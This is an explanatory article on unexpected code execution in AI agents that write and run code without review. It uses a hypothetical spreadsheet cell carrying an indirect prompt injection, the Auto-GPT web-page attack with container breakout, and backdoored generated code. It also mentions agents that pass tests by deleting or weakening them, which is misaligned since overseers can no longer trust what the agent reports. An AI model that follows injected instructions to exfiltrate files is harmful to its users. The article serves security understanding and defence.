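# Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents That Write and Run Code in One Turn

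## What is unexpected code execution in an AI agent?

Unexpected code execution is a security risk in AI agents that can run programs. It occurs when an agent runs code that does something nobody responsible for the agent authorised, most often because text from an outsider influenced what the agent wrote. The risk arises when an agent writes a program or command and runs it immediately, before anyone reads it, as is now common.

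An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. The model itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input, carries out its requests and returns the results. Each request is a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and supplies the values to use, such as a command to run. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks. Its catalogue of threats to agents, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists running code as a typical built-in tool, alongside web browsing and mathematical calculation.

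An interpreter is a program that takes code as text and executes it. Examples include Python and command shells, the programs through which people type commands to an operating system. When an agent has an interpreter as a tool, a single tool call can contain a whole program. Some agents do nearly all their work this way, a design called code as action.

Some developers use "turn" to mean a single response from the model. For this subject, it is more useful to define a turn as everything an agent does between receiving a user's message and replying to it. Such a turn may include many model responses and many runs of code, with the output of each run added to the model's input for the next response. The user may see only their request and the final answer.

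### A supplier's spreadsheet

Suppose a finance team asks an agent for monthly totals from a supplier's spreadsheet. The agent opens the file, reads a few rows to learn the column layout, writes a short Python program that adds up the invoices by month, runs it and reports the totals. One cell in the delivery notes column contains instructions addressed to the agent.

If a member of the team had written the Python, that cell would do nothing, because a script that sums the amounts column doesn't use the notes. The agent's harness, however, puts the cell's contents into the model's input, in the same stream of text as the team's request. OWASP describes the underlying weakness as a "lack of separation between data and instructions". If the model follows the instructions in the cell, its next program will add up the invoices and also do whatever else they specify, such as copying other files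 in the folder to an internet address. The totals may well be correct, so the team has no reason to look further.

The text in the cell is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is indirect because it arrives in material the model reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model.

If the injection works, the supplier gains remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine without physical access or an account there. In conventional software, RCE usually starts when an attacker finds a defect in how a program handles input, and the vendor then fixes the defect. An agent can give an outsider the same power without such a defect, because it is built to run newly written code. The outsider may not need to write the code, since the model can write it from a plain English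 description of the desired effect. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that announced OWASP's list of agent risks, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario call such routes "natural-language execution paths" to RCE.

### Three arrangements for running the code

Whether the cell runs depends a lot on who or what starts the program. In the oldest arrangement, the model suggests code and a person runs it. For example, an employee asks a chatbot for a script, copies the answer and runs it on their own computer. If they read the script first, they can see the lines that upload files.

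In another arrangement, the agent writes the code, and the harness waits for a person's approval before running it. The harness shows an approval prompt, which asks the person to allow a particular action. The person answers yes or no and no longer has to copy anything.

The agent can also run the code without asking for approval, which developers often call an auto-run mode. The finance team sends its request, and the agent opens the file, writes the program, executes it and answers within one turn. Only the model's own tendency to ignore instructions like those in the supplier's cell, and whatever automatic checks the harness applies, can prevent those instructions from affecting the code that runs. Unexpected code execution matters most in this last arrangement, which is the focus of the rest of the discussion.

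Real products mix these approaches. An agent may run commands on an allowlist, a list of commands or destinations that need no approval, and stop for approval before running others. Users also blur the distinction between these approaches. In "vibe coding", a developer describes the wanted software in plain language and accepts what the model produces. Velida points out in *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* that the code sometimes runs without the developer having fully reviewed it. For security purposes, pasting a script into a terminal without reading it is close to auto-run.

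### What makes the execution unexpected

The finance team in the spreadsheet case wanted the agent to run code, so it would be odd to call the running itself unexpected. Zealynx, a security audit firm, explains in *OWASP ASI05 Explained* that execution is unexpected when the agent runs attacker-influenced code that the operator "never intended to authorise". The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and is responsible for what it does.

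The team meant the agent to run Python to work out these totals, but the operating system enforces only which files and network addresses the account running Python may access. Code that uploads the payroll file can therefore run just as code that adds up invoices can, because both stay within the account's permissions.

A reviewer cannot always identify unexpected code from the code alone. A program that copies every file in a folder to a remote server is theft in the spreadsheet case, but a good response to a request for a backup. To judge the program, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for, and preferably where the idea of copying the files came from.

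Unexpected code execution can happen without an attacker. Language models sometimes write wrong code, and OWASP's first public draft of its entry on the risk listed "code hallucination", in which the model invents harmful or exploitable code, among the common examples. In one of the draft's scenarios, a development agent asked for a security patch produces code with a hidden backdoor, perhaps because of poisoned training data or a hostile prompt. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has also run code that its operator did not authorise. The damage may be as bad as in an attack, but RCE is the wrong term for it because no outsider chose what the agent ran.

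### How OWASP defines the risk

OWASP gives the risk different labels in two documents that it keeps aligned. The older label comes from its threat catalogue, which grew out of work that OWASP began publishing in February 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, lists seventeen threats, including T11, "Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks". T11 covers attackers who inject malicious code, trigger unintended behaviour or execute unauthorised scripts by exploiting the environments where AI-generated code runs.

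Three scenarios accompany the definition. In one, an attacker manipulates an agent that manages a company's servers into generating configuration scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and disable logging. In another, a workflow system runs AI-written scripts that contain backdoors. In the third, ambiguous wording leads an email agent to send sensitive messages to an outsider. This last scenario fits the definition less well because it mentions no interpreter or agent-written code, and it could just as easily be classified as misuse of an email tool.

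The newer label is ASI05, "Unexpected Code Execution", the fifth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) published that list on 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners as contributors. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a newsletter article by a member of the list's review board, quotes the core of the entry, in which attackers exploit "code-generation features or embedded tool access" and escalate to RCE, local misuse or exploitation of internal systems. The article's examples include injected prompts, unsafe function calls and installing unverified or malicious software packages.

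This covers more than the spreadsheet case, including agents that write programs, agents that only pass text to a command shell, and applications in which some component evaluates text as code even though nobody thought of it as an interpreter. The draft, for instance, mentioned memory systems that execute what they should only store. *Agentic Security*, a slide presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the leaders of the Top 10, summarises the entry as unsafe code generation, deserialisation (rebuilding a program's objects from stored data, which can set off code) or shell execution, triggered by "crafted prompts or poisoned inputs".

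Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI05 with an attack that the security company Positive Security demonstrated. It follows the same path as the spreadsheet example, with a web page in place of the cell. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, received a routine task that led it to a page an attacker controlled. Text on the page told the agent to download and run a script, and it did so without adequate validation. The script ran inside a Docker container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but the container was also misconfigured, so the script's commands could break out and run on the host machine.

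### How it differs from neighbouring risks

Prompt injection and improper output handling both come from OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications, which predates its list for agents. The 2025 edition numbered them LLM01 and LLM05, and most writing about ASI05 still uses those numbers. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition keeps prompt injection first but puts improper output handling last. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although relatively few incidents have been recorded.

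Prompt injection is a way for an outsider to influence a model, and unexpected code execution is one possible result. The spreadsheet cell is an injection whether or not the agent can run Python, but with a chatbot that can only reply with text, the worst result might be a false total. Unexpected code execution can also happen without an injection, for example through hallucinated code or a malicious software package.

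Improper output handling is closer to unexpected code execution. Sotiropoulos defines it as inadequate validation of a model's output before another component uses it, and RCE is already among its listed consequences. Typically, an application's developer expected harmless text, such as a date or a product name, and passed it unchecked to a part of the program that could execute it. In a code-running agent, everything the model sends to the interpreter is supposed to be code, so the check has to examine what the code does, not whether the output is code. OWASP's threat catalogue introduces T11 as "unlike" the two older risks, while the draft of ASI05 describes a risk that "builds on" them. The second wording seems more accurate, since the older problems remain and the agent adds a direct route from them to a running program.

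Unexpected code execution (ASI05 in OWASP's Top 10) is hardest to distinguish from tool misuse (ASI02). Resilient Cyber quotes OWASP's definition of tool misuse: the agent stays within its authorised privileges but applies a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way", for example by deleting valuable data or leaking information. Python is a legitimate tool that the finance team's agent had permission to use, so the program that uploads the team's files is tool misuse by this definition. Velida, following OWASP's description of ASI05, distinguishes the two risks by outcome. ASI05 concerns execution that compromises the host or container, persists there, or escapes from a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions running code can reach. On this reading, the spreadsheet attack clearly becomes ASI05 once the program leaves something running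 after the turn ends.

OWASP does not classify unexpected code execution consistently. Its threat catalogue includes, under tool misuse, a scenario in which a prompt injection leads an agent to execute a malicious command through a shell tool, which would serve equally well as a definition of T11. Classifications of known incidents also vary. An attacker planted a destructive prompt in the source code of Amazon's Q coding agent, and it went out to users in an update but failed to work as intended. OWASP lists the incident under supply chain attacks, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues list it under tool misuse. Counts of "ASI05 incidents" are therefore unreliable, and an incident with a different label may still have involved code execution.

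It is still practical to treat code execution separately from the misuse of other tools, because it lets an outsider who gains influence over the model do much more. Velida's own agent answers questions about health data using twelve tools, all of which only read records, and ordinary software rejects invalid date arguments. An attacker who completely controlled that model could make it look up the wrong records but could do little else through those tools. If the same agent had a Python interpreter, the attacker could also do anything that a program can do with the agent's files, passwords and network access.

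## How does an agent write and run code in one turn?

While the finance team waits for its totals, the harness runs a short loop. Most agents that run code use some version of it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without the details, it looks like this:

```
input = instructions + tool definitions + the user's request
repeat:
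    response = model(input)
    if response has no tool call:
        show response to the user and end the turn
    code = extract_code(response)
    # a check could stand here
    output = run(code)
    input = input + response + output
```

The harness first assembles the input. Codex combines general instructions, a list of tools, a note on what the sandbox permits, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The shell tool's definition is a few lines long. It requires only a command and doesn't limit what that command can be.

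The model then generates a response, and the harness must distinguish a tool call from ordinary prose. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, explains that developers train models to put special markers around a tool call. The markers correspond to no text that a user could type. Between them, the model usually writes the call in JSON, a format for structured data. The harness can therefore extract the code by simple parsing: it finds the tool's name, "shell", and a string of characters, without having to determine what the string will do.

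Next the harness passes the string to an interpreter and collects whatever the program prints, including error messages. It adds this output to the model's input and queries the model again. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, including everything the program printed. Markers show that the output came from a tool, but according to Varda and Pai, the model otherwise processes it just as it processes the user's words.

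The turn ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. If the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and carries on.

### The place for a check

After the code is extracted, it has no effect until it runs. A person could read it then, or the harness could check it against an allowlist. The loop works without either step, and leaving them out makes it shorter.

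OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide to a tool it has since retired, included a sample loop of this kind. A comment above the line that runs the model's command reads "here we just trust the command!" OpenAI had left out the security checks for brevity and told developers not to run untrusted commands in production without further safeguards.

In its guide to the replacement tool, OpenAI advises developers to inspect each command before running it and to require approval for destructive ones. One sample in the guide turns approval on but supplies a function that approves every request. The sample is harmless as written because the part that should run commands is a placeholder. If a developer fills in the placeholder and leaves the approval function unchanged, the agent will run commands without any check.

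In finished products, the user can often remove the pause for approval with one setting. OpenAI says that when Codex's approval policy is set to `never`, "Codex doesn't stop for approval prompts". A separate setting controls the sandbox, so turning off the prompts doesn't by itself give the code more access.

### The spreadsheet in a harmless turn

Suppose this month's spreadsheet contains nothing hostile. The delivery note in its first row says the driver left two boxes at reception. The finance team's agent has Python as a tool and runs in auto-run mode.

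1. The harness sends the model the team's request, the file's name and the definition of the Python tool. The model responds with a program that opens the file and prints the first five rows.
2. The harness runs the program and adds the printed rows to the input, including the note about the boxes. The model writes a second program, which groups the invoices by month and adds up the amounts.
3. The second program stops with an error, because some amounts include a currency sign and Python treats them as text. The harness adds the error message to the input. The model writes a third program that removes the sign first.
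4. The third program prints the totals. The model puts them in a short table and makes no tool call, so the harness shows the reply and ends the turn.

The agent ran three programs, and the team saw none of them. The task didn't require the delivery notes, but they entered the model's input in step 2 because the first program printed every column. The failed program did no damage, since it only read the file. If it had been renaming or deleting files, it might have processed only some of them before the error stopped it.

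### Three ways to give a model an interpreter

In one design, called code as action, the agent uses its tools by writing code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, publishes *smolagents*, an open-source library for building such agents, which it distinguishes from "agents being used to write code". The harness makes each tool available as a Python function, and the model writes a program that calls the functions it needs. Even when asked about the weather, a smolagents agent may well write Python to call its search tool.

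Codex has a general shell tool alongside others, such as tools for updating a plan or searching the web. The model makes structured calls to all of them, but one field of the shell call holds a command, which can start any program the account is allowed to use on the machine, including Python. The model can therefore do about as much as it could with code as action. The developer has chosen to include a shell, though, and the harness receives each command separately.

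The third design hides the interpreter inside a library function. PandasAI is a Python library for asking questions about tables in plain language. In an early version described by PandasAI, a developer passes a table and a question, such as which five countries are happiest, in one function call. The library sends the question and the first rows of the table to a model, which returns Python code to answer it. The library then executes the generated code, as PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* states.

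Charting libraries can work the same way. According to its documentation, Vizro-AI's `plot()` method ran generated code through `exec()`, Python's built-in function for running text as code. It did this partly for self-debugging, so `plot()` could handle the whole loop of writing, running and fixing code.

Developers who read the documentation will know all this. But the calling code shows only a question going in and an answer or a chart coming out, and nothing in it suggests a need for a sandbox. An analyst on the finance team could build a small reporting page with such a library and never think of it as an agent. The supplier's delivery notes would still reach a model whenever they appeared in the table's first rows, and the model's code would still run. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the company's security testers found this pattern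 in one of its own analytics workflows. The workflow used a third-party library to turn questions into Python, which the application then executed.

The designs also differ in who can add a check. With a shell tool or code as action, the developer usually writes or configures the loop and can add a check there. With a hidden interpreter, someone else's library both extracts and executes the code, so the developer depends on whatever controls that library offers.

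### From a calculator to a loop

The first well-known systems of this kind used the interpreter as a calculator. Around 2022, language models could often break a word problem into the right steps but still get the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for "program-aided language models", had the model write the steps as a Python program and left the calculation to the interpreter. For example, to find how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three, the model writes a line of code for each fact and a last line that adds up the balls, and Python computes the answer.

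The method worked well on the models of the time. On a standard set of grade-school maths problems, OpenAI's code model Codex (not the later agent of the same name) solved 72.0% by writing programs and 65.6% by reasoning in words. Gao and colleagues then made the problems harder by replacing a number in each with a random one of up to seven digits. The model still solved about 61% with programs, but just over 20% in words. In 16 of the 25 problems they checked, its worded reasoning was nearly identical with and without the large numbers, so the arithmetic was the main cause of failure.

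A program for a word problem needs no files or network access. In these experiments, each program ran once, after the model had finished writing. Gao and colleagues mentioned that the harness could run the program in pieces and feed the results back to the model, but they didn't do this, for simplicity.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeAct, a design in which the agent acts on its environment only by writing Python. The model then reads the interpreter's output, including any errors. The paper compares CodeAct with two formats that were already common, in which the model names a tool and its arguments either in JSON or in a line of text with a fixed pattern. Both formats suit one call at a time, whereas a Python program can store a result, pass it to another tool and repeat the process for every item in a list.

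The first experiment tested 17 models on tasks that needed a single tool call, where loops and variables don't help. For most models, code did as well as the other formats or better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of code in the models' training data.

The second experiment used 82 harder tasks, written for the paper, in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. Most needed several calls to several tools. Each model got no worked examples and could take at most ten steps, which the paper calls "turns". The table gives the success rate for five of the models, with the average number of steps in brackets.

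| Model | Python code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) | 51.2% (7.0) | 26.8% (8.8) | 20.7% (9.2) |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% (9.1) | 3.7% (9.8) | 3.7% (9.8) |

Wang and colleagues report that code raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points and took up to 30% fewer actions than the other formats. GPT-4's results roughly match both figures, and GPT-3.5's success rate rose slightly more. Code had the best success rate, or tied for the best, with 12 of the 17 models, but Claude Instant did clearly better with JSON. The results for weak models are weak evidence, because each task counts for 1.2 points and code's lead with Llama is only six tasks.

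All these models are several generations old. Wang and colleagues already suspected that some developers had trained their models specifically to produce JSON tool calls, which would shrink the advantage of code. These results are therefore not a good reason to expect a gain of 20 points from a current model.

### Why designers removed the pause

One attraction was automatic error correction. Interpreters already produce error messages for human programmers, and a model can use the same messages. Wang and colleagues built a training set of about 7,000 interactions and favoured those in which a model first hit an error and later fixed it. OpenAI's shell guide likewise tells developers to return failures and timeouts so that the model can decide whether to retry. In the spreadsheet turn, a person approving each run would have had to read a failed program before the working one.

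Designers also wanted agents that could work unattended. OpenAI presented its local shell loop as a way for a model to build, test and run software "without additional intervention by a user". A turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Someone who spent ten seconds approving each of 200 commands would need more than half an hour and would have to stay at the keyboard throughout.

The remaining attraction is that one program can carry out many operations. The agent can still pause for approval before running the program, and fewer approvals are needed. But the reviewer has to read a longer program, with loops and conditions whose effects depend on data that nobody has looked at yet.

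### Tools called from code in current products

Since late 2025, several companies have turned code as action into a general way of calling tools. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, including a service that executes customers' code, introduced one version in *Code Mode* (2025), published on 26 September. In Code Mode, the model gets a single tool, which runs TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. The other tools appear as functions that the model's code can call.

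Varda and Pai, who designed it, argue that models have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. They also point out that in the older arrangement every result must pass through the model, even if the model only copies it into the next call. The feature was still experimental in June 2026, when Cloudflare's *Code Mode* described the generated code as a compact plan that can loop, branch and filter data.

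Anthropic released a similar feature, programmatic tool calling, for its Claude models in November 2025. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model makes 20 requests and reads thousands of expense items. With code, it writes one script that does all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those who overspent.

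OpenAI followed with its own version on 9 July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6, according to Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026). OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* explains that the model writes JavaScript, which can call tools in parallel and process their results before the model reads any of them.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that the benefit has changed since CodeAct. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, calling the tools from code cut input tokens (the units of text developers pay for) by about 38% without changing accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each step needs only one or two calls, scores also stayed the same, but costs rose by about 8%. Web research results improved by an average of 11%, with 24% fewer input tokens. Wang and colleagues used different tasks, so the figures can't be compared directly. Still, the main reason for recent models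 to write code seems to be lower cost on large jobs, with better answers on some of them.

Calling tools from code also changes where a developer can place a check. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted versions, the provider runs the program on its own systems. When the program calls a tool in the developer's application, it pauses and the application receives the request. The developer can inspect that call, but only after the program has started running. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, including those from hosted programs. For actions that change data or need approval, it recommends ordinary tool calls by default "to preserve a clear authorization boundary".

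### Whose privileges the code has

When a harness starts an interpreter on the same machine, the operating system normally runs it under the harness's user account, so the generated code can access the same files as that account. In OpenAI's retired sample loop, commands run in the harness's current folder unless the model names another. They also receive a copy of the harness's environment variables, which are named settings where developers often keep passwords and access keys. These would typically include the sample's key for OpenAI's paid API, so any command the model wrote could read it.

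Other products have more restrictive defaults. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, smolagents by default runs generated code in the user's own environment, but through a restricted interpreter that loads only the packages the user has listed. Hugging Face calls this "not watertight". OpenAI's hosted shell runs commands in a container on OpenAI's systems, without administrator rights and, by default, without outbound network access.

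When the interpreter is hidden, the generated code has the application's privileges, which may far exceed those of the person asking the question. For example, a sales manager may be allowed to see one chart on a reporting page, while the page's software can read the whole customer database. If that software runs the generated code in its own process, the code can read the database too.

Even a well-isolated program gains privileges through the tools it can call. Cloudflare's sandboxed code has no general internet access and never receives an access key, because software outside the sandbox holds the keys and adds them to each request. Varda and Pai conclude that the model cannot write code that leaks a key. The code can still do whatever the tool permits with that key, so if the tool can delete invoices, so can the program. OpenAI's JavaScript runtime has no general-purpose filesystem and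 cannot start other programs, but a developer may let its code call a local shell tool, which gives the code access to files and lets it start programs. Codex's sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool but not tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

If an accountant starts the finance team's agent on a laptop with no sandbox, all three programs in the harmless turn run under the accountant's user account. They can open the shared drives and anything else the accountant can open without typing another password.

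## What did review before execution provide?

Nobody read any of the three programs in the finance team's harmless turn before they ran. Older workflows usually put a person between writing code and relying on it, and some added a delay and a test server. The table compares four workflows. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which colleagues can read and discuss before someone merges it.

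| Workflow | Who reads the code | When it first runs | Whose privileges it has | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete in an editor | The programmer, as each suggestion appears | When the programmer next runs the program | The programmer's | The saved file and its history |
| Code copied from a chatbot | The person who copies it, if anyone | When that person runs it | That person's | The chat, and any copy the person keeps |
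| Pull request with automated tests | The author and usually a colleague | In the tests, often before the colleague reads it | The test server's at first, the application's after release | The change, the comments, the test results and the approver's name |
| Agent that runs its own code | Often nobody | As soon as the model has written it | Those of the harness's account, unless a sandbox restricts them | Whatever the harness logs |

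Even with a pull request, code often runs before a reviewer opens it, because the tests start automatically. Protection then depends on the environment the code runs in, which varies. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that automated tools working on pull requests may have access to an organisation's secrets.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels by what the agent may do and what a person still approves. It singles out two changes between levels as important for security. The first is when the agent starts to execute actions, because a flaw can then affect the developer's machine. The second is when the person approves only the finished result, because a flaw may already have reached shared systems by then.

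### What review supplied

An employee who asked a chatbot for a script knows what it is for, so an upload will look wrong to them even if they are a mediocre programmer. A reviewer further from the request has a harder job. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that the reviewer of an agent's pull request has to reconstruct the intent behind it from the diff, the display of changed lines. Reviewers also tend to focus on the change they expected and miss edits to other files, which OWASP calls the most common review failure in this kind of work. In auto-run mode, the model has to judge whether a program fits the request, using input that also contains the supplier's cell.

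Review took time, and the delay itself was useful. OWASP advises teams to block software packages below a minimum age. The wait can help even if nobody on the team reads the package, because someone elsewhere may find and report a problem before the team installs it. There is no such delay when an agent writes and runs a program in one turn.

A reviewer also had a fixed text to check, and anything the reviewer or an automatic scanner found in it still applied if the interpreter later ran the same text. An agent, by contrast, writes a new program after each result, and the same request can produce different code the next time. Checking the program it wrote for January's invoices therefore tells the finance team little about the one it writes for February's.

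A pull request keeps a record of who approved the change. If something goes wrong, colleagues can ask that person what they believed the code would do. OWASP recommends a human owner for every AI-generated change, and a record of who approved it and which tool and model version produced it. When an agent runs a program under an accountant's account, the operating system may record only that the account ran Python.

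Finally, a separate test environment limited the damage from mistakes. A program that deletes the wrong folder on a test server destroys only a copy, whereas the finance team's agent runs its first attempt on the real spreadsheet. However, OWASP warns that agents sometimes make tests pass by deleting the failing ones or weakening what they check.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that review also helps software teams share knowledge of the code and train newcomers. These benefits matter less for a program that exists for two seconds.

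### Programs that never reach a scanner

Many teams automatically scan their code for dangerous patterns. The scanner usually checks a repository, which stores a project's files and their history, so it misses code that never enters the repository.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers used coding agents. To count security flaws, they ran the Semgrep scanner on each project before and after every commit (a saved change to the repository) and counted new findings in the files the commit changed.

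A repository scan suits code that stays in the project, but it doesn't cover a command that the agent passed straight to a shell, or a script that it saved, ran and deleted before the commit. Shell commands made up more than 45% of the 2 million tool calls in the data, while only about 16% edited or wrote files. This indicates how much of an agent's activity a repository scan leaves out, but not how dangerous that activity is, because many of the commands merely listed files or managed the project's history. Even among the code that agents wrote into files, only 59% survived into commits.

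The harness briefly holds the text of every program and could save it. Baumann and colleagues had complete session records because the developers had installed a logging tool and agreed to share what it recorded. Such records seem to be uncommon. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

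### Insecure code and hostile code

Insecure code has a flaw that an attacker may exploit later. Suppose the finance team's agent builds a web page where suppliers can look up their invoices, and the page inserts whatever a supplier types into a database query without checking it. The page works, and it does no harm until someone puts it online and an attacker finds the flaw. That may take months, and a reviewer can still fix the flaw in that time.

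Hostile code does its harm on the first run. If the instructions in the supplier's cell lead the agent to write a program that uploads the folder, the files have been sent by the time the program ends. A reviewer who reads the program that afternoon can change the passwords and warn the people affected, but can't undo the upload. Review after execution can therefore catch insecure code in time, but not hostile code or code that deletes data by mistake.

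Most security research on AI-written code is about flaws that make the code insecure. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people alone. A program that uploads a folder could pass the same scan because it may contain no programming flaw.

An experiment by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, suggests that a later review, before release, could catch many of the security flaws in code that agents write. The researchers removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each task came in two versions, one with secure code elsewhere in the project that resembled the missing section, and one where that similar code was insecure. The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points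 lower on average in the insecure version, evidently because the agents copied the bad examples. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

An agent can also write hostile code into a project without running it, for instance in a script that runs the next time somebody builds the software. A reviewer who reads the change before that build can still prevent the harm.

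### Fifty minutes of every hour

It may seem that someone should simply read each program before it runs. Suppose an agent runs 150 programs an hour and a person spends 20 seconds on each:

150 × 20 seconds = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes

Spending 20 seconds on each review leaves ten minutes of the hour for everything else. At 24 seconds each, reviews would fill the hour. With two agents working at the original pace, 20-second reviews would take 100 minutes. Twenty seconds is enough to read a short command, but probably not a long script.

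The figure of 150 commands an hour is illustrative but not far-fetched. SWE-chat sessions averaged about nine tool calls per user message, roughly four of them shell commands. At that rate, 150 commands correspond to fewer than 40 messages. One developer might not send that many in an hour, but an agent working unattended, or several working in parallel, could still run 150 commands in that time.

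People have spent far less time than this checking AI output. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens of experienced developers at work. When the developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is a little over five minutes an hour, enough to read 16 programs at 20 seconds each.

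### How much agent-written code people read

In three surveys, developers reported how much AI-generated code they review. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 75% said they read every line. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code report, and 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code, while 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up.

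These figures don't establish a decline, because the questions and the respondents differed. The 2025 trial involved only 16 developers, all working on projects they knew well. People may also overstate how carefully they read.

Public records of pull requests avoid that last problem, but they can miss reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. A person may still have read some of the others, since a developer can read code in an editor and merge it without comment.

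The contrast with human authors is also smaller than it appears from those numbers. Based on the study's counts, in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers participated in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

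Agarwal and colleagues found that review increased over time in similar records. Among agents' pull requests that developers merged, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the usual rate for human authors. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The matching figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

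When people do review AI-written code, they seem to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

Some staff at the companies that build the models have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is one person's account, but they also found that human review comments per line of code were falling in leading open-source AI projects.

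Figures on vibe coding can mislead about how much code developers review, because definitions of the term differ. *Vibe Coding* (2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, under which code that a developer has reviewed, tested and understood isn't vibe-coded, even if a model wrote every line. Baumann and colleagues use the term for sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and they found that the share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Their definition covers developers who read every line and change nothing as well as those who don't read the code at all.

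All these figures concern code that somebody kept or proposed to keep, so they don't measure how often anyone reads the programs that an agent runs and discards within a turn. People who review code carefully may not give those programs the same attention. Wu and colleagues found that careful code reviewers were not significantly less likely than others to approve agents' actions without looking closely.

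### The case that little has changed

Developers ran unread code long before they had agents. Installing a package can run its publisher's scripts, and building a project can run more. A developer may depend on hundreds of packages without reading the code in any of them. Someone who objects to an agent running an unread program therefore needs a reason for accepting unread installers.

Review did not reliably find defects either. Sun and colleagues note that vulnerabilities persist even in widely used and heavily scrutinised projects. About half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. If people merge 14% of human-written pull requests without human review, it is unfair to compare agents with a workplace where someone reads everything.

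This argument is strong for insecure code, since reviewers have always let some of it through and an agent mostly adds to the volume. It is weaker for hostile code. A reader who knows what a ten-line invoice program is for can notice that it uploads files without having to find a subtle flaw in a large change, although an attacker may try to disguise the upload.

The comparison with packages also leaves out some of the protection that packages have. Everyone who installs a particular version of a package normally gets the same files from a known source, so security companies can scan them and one user's discovery can protect the rest. The program that a supplier's cell produces may exist only once, on one laptop, where nobody else can find and report it. Running unread installers is also a poor precedent for safety, because attackers do publish malicious packages. Agents install packages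 too, so they carry that risk as well as the new one.

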